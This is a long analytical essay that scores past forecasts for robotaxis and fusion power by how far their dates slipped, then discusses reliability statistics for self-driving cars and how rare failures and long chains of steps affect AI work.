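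The same objection applies to Waymo's count of ten cities. In the four cities it opened in February, Waymo invited selected people who had downloaded its app, and said it would open the service to everyone later in the year. Without those four, it had six. It also opened Denver, San Diego and Tampa gradually, in September. By the strictest count, Waymo may still not have reached ten, which would give Christiano's 2016 forecast a ratio of at least 1.47, so the dispute over invitations barely changes his score.

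It matters more for the forecast he made in 2023. His median was 2.5 years, or January 2026, for a member of the public to be able to hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. The February launch brought the total to only nine if each metro area counts once, under its main city, because Orlando is not among the 50 largest cities. But Waymo also served parts of San Jose and Mesa, which are both among the 50 largest, and counting them makes 11. After the September launches, the total is at least ten either way, provided invitation-only service counts. The ratio is therefore about 1.0 if San Jose and Mesa count, about 1.25 if the tenth city came in September, and at least 1.37 if invitation-only service does not count.

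Some of the original bets also required a service to cover more than half of a city's commutes, with trips counted as not covered if bad weather stopped the cars or if they started or ended outside the service's zone. If the cars could run on 95% of days but only half of all commutes fell inside the zone, the service would cover 47.5% and fall short. Christiano's median forecast for meeting this requirement was 3.5 years, or January 2027. No operator publishes the figures needed to settle these bets.

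A single event landing close to a forecaster's median date is weak evidence of skill, since half of all events should come before the median and half after. Christiano did not claim much precision. He first wrote 2 and 2.5 years, then changed both numbers within a minute of posting. When asked, he also said he would take the original bet again at even odds with a deadline of July 2028. On the generous count, he would have won that bet 29 months before the deadline.

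### The sceptics' record

Brooks published his list on 1 January 2018. A "no earlier than" date is wrong only if the event happens before it, so anyone can be safe by choosing a date far enough away. The entries that show skill are those where the event happened shortly after the date.

By that standard, Brooks's best prediction was that driverless taxis would reach ten major US cities no earlier than 2025. They did so about 14 months after the start of that year, while Ford and Lyft had expected to be running driverless fleets by 2021. He also gave 2021 as the earliest year for a first driverless taxi service in a major city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours. Waymo opened its service to the public less than three months before that, in October 2020, but in the suburbs of Phoenix, so Brooks was either slightly wrong or right, depending on whether the suburbs count.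 He predicted the first motorway lane for driverless cars no earlier than 2021, and there still isn't one. That prediction was also right, but the date was so early that it was little help to anyone planning for such a lane.

Brooks's 2032 date did worse. It was the earliest he allowed for a driverless taxi service in a major US city that would take passengers between arbitrary points, even within a restricted area. Waymo's passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco and other cities now choose their own start and destination within the service zone, though the app sometimes asks them to walk to a nearby kerb, much as human taxi drivers do. On a plain reading, the event came about ten years before Brooks's date.

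In his own defence, Brooks objects to Waymo's remote staff. He is right that this isn't what companies had promised, since nobody in 2016 was advertising cars with a support team. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used data from California's regulator to count 161,824 stops for remote help in the third quarter of 2026. That is about four for every 100 rides, so most rides had none. Waymo does depend on remote staff to some extent, but its service is very different from one with a driver.

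Brooks has also stopped applying the objection to one of his own predictions. In July 2026, he relaxed the test for his forecast that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. The test now allows remote help, but not a safety driver in either front seat. If the relaxed test is right for that forecast, it should also be right for his 2032 prediction about arbitrary pick-up points, which by that test has been wrong for years. His July list still treats the 2032 prediction as open.

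In the same post, Brooks declared some predictions correct before their dates had arrived, including the one about 50 cities. He expected Waymo to go from five major cities in 2025 to ten in 2026, and could not see it growing fivefold in 2027. Waymo had reached 15 by the end of October, so getting to 50 would now require a little more than tripling that number. It has named 15 more cities that it plans to open, which would bring it to only 30, so Brooks will probably be right, though by a smaller margin than he thought.

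He also predicted that no major city would ban parking and human-driven cars from a large area before 2027, and that one would do so by 2031. The first prediction is safe, but he now says the second is in grave danger because no city except perhaps Singapore has even considered such a ban. He was too optimistic about how cities would respond to robotaxis, and he also underestimated where the cars could go.

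In 2019, Urmson correctly predicted small deployments within five years. He also predicted that the phase-in would take 30 to 50 years. Nobody can judge that until at least 2049, but there is no sign yet that his estimate was too long. Waymo has roughly 4,000 cars, about one in every 70,000 vehicles on American roads.

### Robotaxis at the end of 2026

Waymo is by far the largest robotaxi operator in the United States. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reported that it was operating in 15 US cities at the end of October. Counts vary by about one between sources. After the September launches, Compton counted 14 cities, while Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas.

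Waymo is missing dates of its own. According to Hong, it raised $16 billion in February and planned to use the money to open in over 20 new cities by the end of the year, including London and Tokyo. By the end of October it had added nine. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in February that Waymo was on track to serve over a million rides a week by the end of the year. It gave more than 400,000 rides a week in February and more than 500,000 in October. After growing by about a quarter in eight months, it would have had to double in the last two or three months of the year to reach a million. At its growth rate from February to October, it would get there in late 2028, a slippage ratio of about 3.

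Waymo's growth has slowed in California, where it does most of its business. According to Hubbard, it provided about 357,000 rides a week there in September, a record and 50% more than a year earlier, but only 8% above April's peak. Rides had fallen to about 288,000 a week in July and August. The dip coincided with a pause in motorway driving that began in May after safety incidents. Waymo suspended motorway rides again in November.

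Waymo's cars have been driving more without passengers. In the third quarter they drove 33.3 million miles in California, 18% more than in the second, while the number of rides fell by 3%. They had no passenger for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1% in the second quarter. The cars drove about 8.2 miles for every ride, 4.25 of them with a passenger on board. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been driving in areas Waymo hasn't opened yet, or that they may have been badly spread out after the pause. We can't tell which from the regulator's data. If the fleet did grow faster than demand, more cars alone won't get Waymo to a million rides.

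Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, up from 4,000 in October 2026 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The company took about 14 months to double its fleet from 2,000, and now plans to quintuple it in about the same time. It also appears to spend far more than it earns. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, according to Hong.

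Tesla runs cars without a monitor in eight metro areas in Texas and Florida, but still puts a safety driver in every car in the San Francisco Bay Area. BNN Bloomberg reported in July that customers had travelled 380,000 miles in Tesla's taxis with no monitor. Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March. In November Tesla overtook Waymo on the Texas register of driverless vehicles, and by 4 December it had 1,958 cars registered there. But the register counts cars with permission to operate, and many may not be carrying passengers yet.

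Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026. In San Francisco it covers a much smaller area than Waymo, and in July Brooks did not consider it really available to the public.

The main robotaxi services outside the United States are in China. Baidu's Apollo Go won permission for fully driverless commercial service in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, and by the end of October 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 driverless rides a week. WeRide, also Chinese, has put autonomous vehicles in more than 60 cities in 13 countries, but its fleet includes buses and street sweepers, so people can hail its taxis in fewer cities.

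### Whose forecasts failed

People who spoke for companies were the least accurate. They usually promised robotaxis in half the time it actually took, or less, and Musk promised them in an even smaller fraction of that time. Bouchard is right that the error went well beyond Musk, since Ford, BMW, Lyft and Google all named dates and missed them. Even Waymo, which succeeded, has set targets for 2026 that it is about to miss. But targets like these do not show what anyone privately thought was likely, and among the company representatives in the table, only Musk gave a probability, in December 2026.

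The evidence about engineers is thinner and points both ways. Urmson was too optimistic in public in 2015, when he led Google's project. By 2019 he was much more cautious, although he was then running another self-driving company and had good reason to sound hopeful. The three engineers Christiano consulted thought ten cities by 2023 was crazy, at about the time Ford and BMW were promising fully automated cars by 2021. So Christiano and Bouchard may both be right, since companies' announcements don't necessarily reflect the doubts of the people building the cars. Three private conversations and one public change of mind are not enough to show that engineers as a group were well calibrated.

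Christiano was the only outside forecaster who left a record with probabilities and a clear milestone. His first forecast was too early by about a third, and his second was close by most ways of counting. Although he had spent only 10 to 20 hours on the subject, he came much closer than the companies did. He had no product to sell and was willing to lose money if he was wrong.

The sceptics were right about the 2010s and early 2020s, and Brooks's date for ten cities was the best of the early forecasts in the table. They were less accurate about when their doubts would stop being justified. Brooks's date for taxis that let riders choose their destination was about ten years too late. The people who bet against Christiano won at the July 2023 deadline, but if they had given him three more years at the same odds, they would have lost by the generous count.

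## How accurate the fusion predictions were

We can measure how far off some robotaxi predictions were because the cars eventually arrived. No fusion plant sells electricity yet, so we know only the minimum error for fusion power predictions whose dates have passed. But researchers have collected fusion forecasts from the past four decades, so we don't have to rely only on the promises people happen to remember.

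### Forty-five forecasts since 1985

Takeda, Keeley and Managi searched the literature for "fusion energy" and similar terms, combined with words such as "years away", "always years" and "breakthrough". After also following up references, they had 45 publications from 1985 to 2022. From each they recorded how many years the author expected fusion to take, using the midpoint of any range. They separated forecasts of the first plant to supply a grid from forecasts of the first commercial plant.

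A 2023 paper concluded that fusion was 19.3 years away in 1993, 28.3 in 2003, 27.8 in 2013 and 17.8 in 2023. It rejects the saying that fusion is always 30 years away as wrong, "technically speaking", and describes progress as accelerating. The four numbers appear to be points on a smooth curve fitted to forecasts of a first fusion plant, not averages of what people said in those years.

Adding each predicted wait to the year of the forecast gives an expected date of 2012 in 1993, 2031 in 2003, and 2041 in both 2013 and 2023. The expected date therefore moved back by about 28 years in 30 years, almost as fast as in the joke. All of that movement came in the first 20 years, and the date then stayed the same for ten years, as it should when a forecast is on schedule. Nobody will know until about 2041 whether the forecasters were right or only agreed with one another.

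Takeda and colleagues also fitted straight lines to the forecasts of how many years remained. Accurate forecasts would give a slope of −1, while a slope of 0 would mean that fusion always stays the same number of years away, as in the joke. They found slopes of −0.43 for one milestone and −0.25 for the other, so the expected dates slipped by 5.7 and 7.5 years per decade. The paper is inconsistent about which milestone has the steeper slope, with one sentence giving it to the first plant and the next to the first commercial plant. The second version is more plausible, because the curve for a first plant fell by only 1.5 years in 30.

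Each slope gives a slippage ratio. Suppose fusion is predicted to be 20 years away and the predicted wait shrinks by only 0.43 years per year. The wait will take 20 ÷ 0.43, or about 46.5 years, to reach zero, which is 2.3 times as long as predicted. The ratio is 1 divided by the size of the slope, however long the predicted wait, so a slope of −0.25 gives a ratio of 4. The ratio of 2.3 is close to the median of at least 2.4 for the companies' robotaxi dates.

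That calculation assumes the old trend will continue. Takeda and colleagues think it won't, because a cubic curve that bends downwards after about 2006 fits the forecasts better than a straight line. But a cubic curve always fits at least as well as a line, so the better fit is weak evidence. The recent fall in the average wait could also reflect a change in who was making forecasts. Private fusion companies, which raise money by promising early dates, became prominent after about 2010. Their forecasts would shorten the average wait even if no individual scientist had become more hopeful.

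The paper acknowledges that its review wasn't systematic and that many of the numbers are opinions rather than technical assessments. It also treats a quoted figure as the view of whoever quoted it, so an article that merely repeated the joke could count as a forecast of 30 years. The search terms were likely to find such articles.

Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, plotted forecasts made between 1986 and 2025, with the year of the forecast on one axis and the predicted date on the other. On such a plot, accurate forecasts form a horizontal line, while forecasts that fit the joke, with fusion always the same number of years away, form a rising one. They conclude that a conventional magnetic fusion reactor won't be available in the foreseeable future.

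Rafelski and Steinmetz took their data points from earlier compilations, which probably include many of the same publications, so their analysis is hardly an independent check. Even a slowly shrinking wait for fusion eventually reaches zero. Rafelski and Steinmetz prefer other routes to fusion, including lasers and fuels that release few neutrons. They also made a dated prediction, saying they would be surprised if no reactor unrelated to ITER, the international test reactor in France, were running before 2039.

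### Ten dated predictions

The literature review leaves out most company promises, so the table below adds individual cases, scored the same way as the robotaxi predictions. A "≥" again marks a lower bound, calculated to 5 December 2026, or to August for SPARC.

| Who and when | Milestone and date | What happened | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Rose, physicist, February 1968 | Fusion on the grid in 25 to 35 years | No plant yet | ≥1.7 on the longest wait |
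| US government fusion plan, July 1976 | A demonstration reactor between 1990 and 2005, depending on the budget | Congress did not fund any of the schedules | – |
| ITER's members, November 2006 | First plasma in 2016 | Now planned for 2034 | ≥2.0 |
| National Ignition Facility (NIF), at its opening in May 2009 | Ignition by September 2012 | Ignition in December 2022 | 4.0 |
| Helion Energy, summer 2014 | A reactor that breaks even in three years | No published result shows it | ≥4.1 |
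| Lockheed Martin, October 2014 | A prototype compact reactor in five years | Lockheed has not produced one | ≥2.4 |
| TAE Technologies, formerly Tri Alpha Energy, January 2019 | Commercial fusion technology in five years | TAE sells no fusion power | ≥1.6 |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), September 2021 | SPARC, its test machine, finished in 2025 | About 80% complete in August 2026 | ≥1.1 |
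| Helion Energy, November 2021 | Net electricity in 2024 | Helion dropped the goal | ≥1.6 |
| Helion Energy, May 2023 | Power for Microsoft by 2028 | Not yet due | – |

The median of the eight ratios is at least about 1.8, lower than for the robotaxi companies. Only one of the eight milestones has happened, so the lower median doesn't mean the fusion forecasters were better. Steven Cowley, director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, told reporters he was confident that a pilot plant could produce more electricity than it consumes by the late 2030s, according to TechSpot. He expects about ten years of testing after that, and a commercial reactor around the middle of the century. If net electricity arrives in 2038, Helion's 2021 prediction will have a ratio of more than 5. If commercial fusion arrives in 2050, TAE's ratio will be about 6, while Rose's will be only 2.3 using the longest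 wait he allowed, because a given delay raises the ratio more when the predicted wait was short.

The 1976 plan can't be scored fairly. It gave a date for each level of spending except the smallest, from 1990 for the largest budget to 2005 for a modest one. Congress didn't fund any of the dated schedules in the following decades, so what happened neither supports nor refutes the planners' confidence.

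Lockheed's engineers said that in under a year they could build and test a reactor small enough to fit on a truck, with a prototype in five years and reactors in use in ten. They published little evidence for this, and the ten-year deadline passed in 2024. TAE's chief executive, Michl Binderbauer, promised commercialisation within five years and mocked the idea that fusion was 20, 30 or 50 years away.

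### ITER's schedule

ITER's members have published several schedules for the same project, so its delays are easier to track than those of other fusion projects. In 2006 they signed the agreement to build it. The machine is a tokamak, which uses magnets to hold plasma in a doughnut shape. Its target is a Q of 10, and it won't generate electricity.

| Schedule adopted | First operation | Full fuel of deuterium and tritium | Wait for first operation |
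|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | – | 10 years |
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 | 9 years |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | 9 years |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | 10 years |

Between 2006 and 2024, the planned date for ITER's first operation slipped by 18 years, from 2016 to 2034, so the expected wait was ten years at both times. In 2018, Science News still reported that ITER would be switched on in 2025. Manheimer (2024), a retired physicist who wants the United States to move its money from magnetic to laser fusion, complains in *Fusion* that the goal of fusion seems to recede by at least a year per year. ITER's first operation receded by an average of exactly one year per year over this period.

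The last delay partly reflects a new definition of the start. The 2016 schedule began with a brief, low-power plasma to test a machine still missing many of its parts. The 2024 schedule drops that test and begins research in 2034 with a more complete machine. The start slipped by nine years, but the date for burning deuterium and tritium slipped by only four, to 2039. The new schedule allows five years between first operation and full fuel, where the 2016 schedule allowed ten. Any trouble in those five years will push back the 2039 date as well.

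### A forecast that came true late

Scientists at NIF planned to reach ignition by the end of September 2012. By NIF's usual test, a Q above 1, they reached it on 5 December 2022, a little over ten years late. The slippage ratio is 4.0 measured from 2009, when the laboratory opened, and about 2.5 measured from 2006, when the ignition campaign began with the same deadline. An organisation that keeps repeating the same date therefore gets a worse ratio each time.

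After NIF missed its target date for ignition, the US agency that funds it questioned, in a 2016 review, whether the laboratory could reach ignition at all with its existing equipment. The laboratory did so six years later. Progress was slow until August 2021, when one shot released about 1.3 megajoules, roughly eight times as much as the best shot that spring. Once fusion reactions heat the fuel enough to cause more fusion reactions, a small improvement in compression greatly increases the energy released. A forecaster extrapolating from the previous ten years would have missed this jump.

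Some physicists count the August 2021 shot as ignition, because the fuel had begun to heat itself faster than it lost heat, even though it released less energy than the lasers supplied. Using that date would reduce the ratio to 3.7. Neither shot brought a power plant much closer, because the lasers use so much electricity. TechSpot reports that they used 422 megajoules for the December 2022 shot, compared with the figure of about 300 given earlier.

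### Helion's changing targets

Helion, a company in Everett, Washington, has promised fusion by an earlier date than almost any other developer, and has changed what it promises. Its machine fires two rings of plasma at each other, squeezes the merged ring with magnets, and lets it expand. The expanding plasma pushes back on the magnetic field and drives a current in the surrounding coils, so the machine needs no steam or turbine.

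In 2014 Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had just put money into Helion, reported that the company's chief executive, David Kirtley, thought Helion could build a break-even reactor in three years. In 2015 Kirtley predicted "scientific net energy gain" in another three years, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft thinks this startup can deliver on nuclear fusion by 2028*. SNS's *Profile on* (2025) reprints a list of Helion's claims, including a 2018 news item that put break-even less than three years away. The list is second-hand, but it is consistent with the earlier predictions. In November 2021 Helion itself announced that it would produce net electricity in 2024, three years later.

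For seven years, Helion's next big result was always about three years away, although its description varied. A representative declined to comment when a reporter asked in 2023 whether Helion had met its 2015 goal. When Gizmodo asked about earlier misses, a spokesperson said results from the sixth prototype gave the company great confidence that it could build a power plant by 2028.

The 2024 goal depended on Polaris, Helion's seventh prototype. In January 2025 Helion said Polaris had recently started operating and that it expected the machine to demonstrate the first electricity produced from fusion, but it no longer specified "net" electricity. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) drew attention to the change in September 2026, but Helion had loosened the milestone before the 2024 deadline passed. In slides for a 2023 energy expo near the site of its planned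 power plant, it had already described the goal as "Demonstrate electricity from fusion".

Rough arithmetic shows how much easier the new goal is. Polaris stores about 50 megajoules of electricity in capacitors and uses it to form and squeeze the plasma. Suppose it recovers 95% of that, the efficiency Helion hopes for, and fusion adds 0.1 megajoules. The capacitors end up with 47.6 megajoules, 2.4 less than they started with, but engineers have still demonstrated electricity from fusion if they can show that the extra 0.1 came from it. To get back more than the machine started with, fusion would have to add over 2.5 megajoules, 25 times as much, or over 7.5 if the machine recovered only 85%. These figures leave out the electricity used by the pumps, cooling and everything else in the building.

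Helion has given two explanations. Neuhauser quotes one from its website, that net electricity "was not well defined within the fusion industry" and caused confusion. Helion's *Converting fusion energy into electricity* says that "net" didn't fit the prototype's commercial goals and wasn't as clear as intended. The term is ambiguous, since the result could depend on whether the pumps are included, but Helion could have specified what it would count. Instead, it chose a goal that a machine can meet while losing energy on every pulse.

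Its claim to be the first to produce electricity from fusion is also in doubt, because Realta Fusion announced in June 2026 that its own machine had lit some light bulbs.

Helion's other target comes from a contract it signed with Microsoft in May 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft would buy electricity by 2028, and that Helion would supply at least 50 megawatts within a year or pay a financial penalty. When construction of the plant, Orion, began in July 2025, Helion (2025) said it was still on track to supply Microsoft with energy by 2028. World Nuclear News' *Helion begins work on fusion power plant* gave the target as 50 megawatts or more after one year of increasing output.

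In 2026 Helion removed from its website the prediction that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028. Helion now promises "initial operations" in 2028, and Neuhauser found no definition of the phrase. Helion's *The world's first fusion power plant* uses the phrase to describe the 2023 agreement, as if it were the original wording.

Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, was blunter at a conference last summer, saying there was "no universe" in which Orion would reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. She said the contract required it to connect to the grid and begin operating by the end of that year. Full power won't come before 2029 or 2030. The original plan allowed a year to build up output, so reaching 50 megawatts in 2029 would be on schedule, and 2030 would be about a year late.

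Microsoft might now receive no electricity in 2028. Neuhauser couldn't establish whether connecting to the grid would include supplying power to it, and neither company would comment. The penalty makes the contract a little like Christiano's bets on robotaxis, since Helion loses something if it is wrong. But outsiders don't know how large the penalty is or exactly what triggers it, so they can't use it to judge Helion's confidence.

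Anyone who wants to score this prediction should decide now which event would fulfill it. If the event is reaching 50 megawatts by the end of 2029, Helion gave itself about 6.6 years. Reaching it a year late would give a ratio of 1.15, and five years late, at the end of 2034, about 1.8. Even then, Helion would beat Cowley's estimate for a commercial reactor by more than a decade.

Some physicists doubt that Helion's approach will work at all. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* reports the objections of John Slough, a Helion co-founder who has since split with the company. He thinks that colliding the plasma rings so fast makes them unstable, and that they will fall apart before enough fusion can occur. A group led by Karl Lackner of Germany's Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics challenged another assumption, that the atomic nuclei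 can stay much hotter than the electrons around them. Ordinary collisions transfer heat from the nuclei to the electrons, which makes the requirements for a power plant much more demanding.

Kirtley replies that Slough is using dated models, and that the pulses are too short for many instabilities to grow. Helion answers Lackner similarly, saying the nuclei only have to stay hotter until the pulse ends. Both answers depend on how the plasma behaves, and Helion publishes very little peer-reviewed data about that. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, says this makes the company's progress hard to assess. He considers the direct recovery of electricity a real advantage, if it works.

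Investors haven't been put off. A week after Neuhauser's article, Helion added $35 million to a funding round it had announced in June, bringing the total to $500 million (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*).

### SPARC and the dates still to come

In 2021, after a successful test of a large magnet, CFS expected to finish its SPARC machine in 2025. SPARC is a tokamak like ITER but much smaller, because it uses stronger magnets. In August 2026, CFS's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said it was about 80% complete (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*).

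Four days after that article, Shankland wrote on the company's blog that SPARC would start operating "in coming months". Its first plasma will be a gentle test. The operators will then raise the power in steps until Q passes 1, which almost certainly won't happen before 2027.

CFS has better reasons for confidence than Lockheed gave. It designed SPARC to reach a Q above 10, so the machine could fall well short of that and still pass 1. Shankland reports that outside physicists had worried mainly about whether CFS could build the magnets, and that CFS has now tested 13 of the main ones with nearly identical results. He also describes two ways to run the plasma that could pass Q = 1, one with the magnets at full strength and one with a weaker field but a hotter plasma edge. These are the company's own arguments, but the first full-power pulses will test them in public.

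SPARC would be the first magnetic machine to pass Q = 1. Rafelski and Steinmetz put the record at 0.63, set in 1997 by JET, a European tokamak in England. SPARC would not produce any electricity, because it has no equipment for generating it. TechSpot reports that Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, expects experimental machines to deliver substantial fusion power within ten years, but in bursts of perhaps 20 seconds at most, which is too short for a grid to use.

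After SPARC, CFS plans to build a power plant of about 400 megawatts in Virginia. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) gives the plant's date as the early 2030s. This date has held up better than SPARC's. When the company started in 2018, Mumgaard spoke of putting fusion on the grid in 15 years, or by 2033. But SPARC is at least a year late and the plant's deadline hasn't changed, so the company has less time to learn from SPARC before it has to finish the plant. ITER's planners made the same kind of adjustment in 2024.

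Sceptics have also made predictions, which would prove wrong if fusion plants reached the grid in the early 2030s. In 2018 Science News wrote that even optimistic estimates put the first fusion plants on the grid no sooner than 2040. *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (Dittmar, 2018), which used data from 2009, reported that the most optimistic believers expected no commercial prototype until after 2050, and concluded that there would never be commercial fusion power. Carter, who worked on a 2021 US report that aimed for a pilot plant by 2040, now thinks one is feasible in the 2030s.

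If Mumgaard's plant takes 1.8 times as long as the 15 years he predicted, which is the median lower bound in the table, it will supply the grid in about 2045. If it takes 2.3 times as long, the ratio implied by the steeper of Takeda and colleagues' slopes, it will do so in about 2052, close to Cowley's estimate for a commercial reactor.

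## Rare failures in driving and in AI work

Fusion developers haven't yet built a working power plant. Robotaxi developers had cars that handled most trips years before they could sell rides in them, and they spent those years reducing the failures that remained. Forecast dates for advanced AI could slip in the same way if the work people expect from it also requires failures to be very rare.

### What a perfect test drive proves

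Americans drive about 92 million miles for every death on their roads. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would take about 7,000 years to cover that distance.

Suppose a self-driving car kills someone every million miles on average, 92 times the rate for human drivers. It has a 99.998% chance of completing a 20-mile demonstration without killing anyone, compared with 99.99998% for a car as safe as a human driver. A passenger therefore learns almost nothing from one perfect ride about which of the two cars it was.

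In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the US research institute RAND, calculated how much driving would settle the matter. They started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or 0.0000000109 per mile. If a car kills at exactly that rate, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that a car is safer than that, testers need a deathless run so long that a car with the human rate would manage it only 5% of the time:

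(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Showing that self-driving cars have a lower death rate than human drivers would take about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person dies along the way, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

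In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor accepted the arithmetic but asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a company that did this would be putting 100,000 cars on the road before it had the evidence that they were safe.

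Another contributor objected that nobody starts from complete ignorance, because engineers take many precautions before a car drives on a public road. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that their car is five times safer than a human driver and a 20% chance that it is three times more dangerous. After 50 million miles without a death, they should be about 95% sure that it is safer. They needed less than a fifth of Kalra and Paddock's mileage, but the result depends on the initial 80%, which overconfident engineers would set too high.

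### Why each nine costs more miles

Each further nine of reliability cuts failures tenfold, and the long tail makes the later nines expensive.

Suppose a car mishandles a thousand kinds of situation, such as a mattress sliding off a lorry or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and each kind comes up once in a million miles. Together they cause a failure every 1,000 miles. Fixing one kind removes only a thousandth of the failures, so the developers have to fix 900 to cut the failure rate tenfold. They first have to find them, and a test fleet needs to drive about 3 million miles to have a 95% chance of meeting any particular kind. For kinds that are ten times rarer, it needs 30 million.

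By this reckoning, each nine of reliability takes ten times as many miles as the one before. In Karpathy's experience at Tesla, each nine took the same amount of work. Both can be true if the fleet and the engineers' tools grow tenfold in the meantime. Simulators also help because engineers can replay a strange event with hundreds of variations, but someone has to see or think of the event first.

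### How Waymo launched without all the nines

Waymo avoided some rare situations by choosing where and when its cars drive. It maps each service area in advance, and it can keep cars off certain roads or stop the service in bad weather. Its first driverless rides for the public were in the suburbs of Phoenix, where the streets are wide and it rarely snows.

Remote assistance handles another part of the problem. When a Waymo car can't work out what to do, it can request help from a person in an office, who looks through its cameras and answers a question or suggests a path, while the car still does the driving. By Hubbard's figures, Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote help about once every 206 miles in the third quarter of 2026. A driverless taxi that got stuck that often without help would be useless, but with it the passenger has a short wait.

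Remote assistance works only when the car detects a problem and has time to get help. A remote worker can't help a car that has misread a junction without detecting the error, or one that has a second to react to a child running into the road. Fatal crashes come from cases like these, which the software has to handle alone.

Remote help can also run short when many cars need it at once. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that responses were slow, cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service.

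### Waymo's crash record

Deaths are too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers yet. Human drivers would have caused about 2.4 deaths over the 220 million miles Waymo's cars had driven by the end of March 2026, and even with no deaths, that distance would fall short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million. A simple count of fatal crashes involving robotaxis would also include one in which the Waymo car did nothing wrong. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died.

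Injuries are much more common than deaths, so differences in injury rates become clear sooner. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They compared crashes over the 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel up to January 2025 against those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions.

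These differences are too large for ordinary quibbles about the comparison to erase. The researchers work for the company, but it has to report its crashes to regulators, so serious ones are hard to leave out. The main limit is that the comparison covers only ordinary streets. Waymo opened motorway rides to the public only in November 2025 and has since paused them twice, in May and November 2026.

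Robotaxis are harder to prove safe on motorways than on streets. A car at 65 miles an hour has nearly seven times the energy of one at 25, so stopping in the lane when confused, which is reasonable on a side street, can cause a serious crash. Human drivers also have fewer fatal crashes per mile on motorways. If their rate there were half the national average, a company would need about 550 million miles without a death to show that its cars were safer than human drivers.

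Waymo has had trouble on ordinary streets too. In December 2025 it recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because some had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Austin's school district had counted at least 19 cases that school year, including some after Waymo changed the software to prevent them. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. According to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting the child, whose injuries were minor.

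When Waymo's software misjudges school buses, the fault is in every car in the fleet rather than in one driver, and the company may have to change or restrict all the cars at once. This helps explain why a service with a far better crash record than human drivers can still have to stop using motorways twice in a year.

### Average-case and worst-case performance

Alyssa Vance related this problem to AI in general in a 2022 essay, *Humans are very reliable agents*. Vance asked why systems that generate text and images had improved so fast while self-driving cars seemed stuck, and concluded that people judge them differently. Machine learning benchmarks measure average-case performance (the share of test questions a model gets right), while driving depends on worst-case performance (how bad the rare failures are).

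Suppose one AI assistant gets 99% of a company's tasks right and its errors are typing mistakes, while another gets 99.9% right but one of its errors deletes the customer database. The company should clearly choose the first, even though the second makes fewer errors.

Vance also estimated how reliable drivers are. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile and someone dies every 100 million miles, one decision in 10 billion is fatal, which is ten nines of reliability. The best models at reading handwritten digits, one of the easiest tasks in machine learning, reached about three nines.

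The comparison is too harsh on the machines because it sets their mistakes against drivers' deaths. In an analysis of its own statistics, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, cites research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks between one time in 200 and one in 100. Most mistakes by drivers do no harm, because the driver notices them or other drivers leave room. Vance's distinction still holds, but it applies to the whole system, including whatever catches the mistakes.

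### Long chains of steps

Reliability also matters when no single mistake is dangerous, if the work has many steps and every step has to be right. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time, but over 1,000 steps that falls to about 37%.

People can finish long projects despite making mistakes because they check their work as they go. Suppose a system that gets 99% of steps right also checks each step, catches 90% of its mistakes, and tries again whenever it catches one. Its rate of uncaught errors falls about tenfold, to one step in 1,000, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%.

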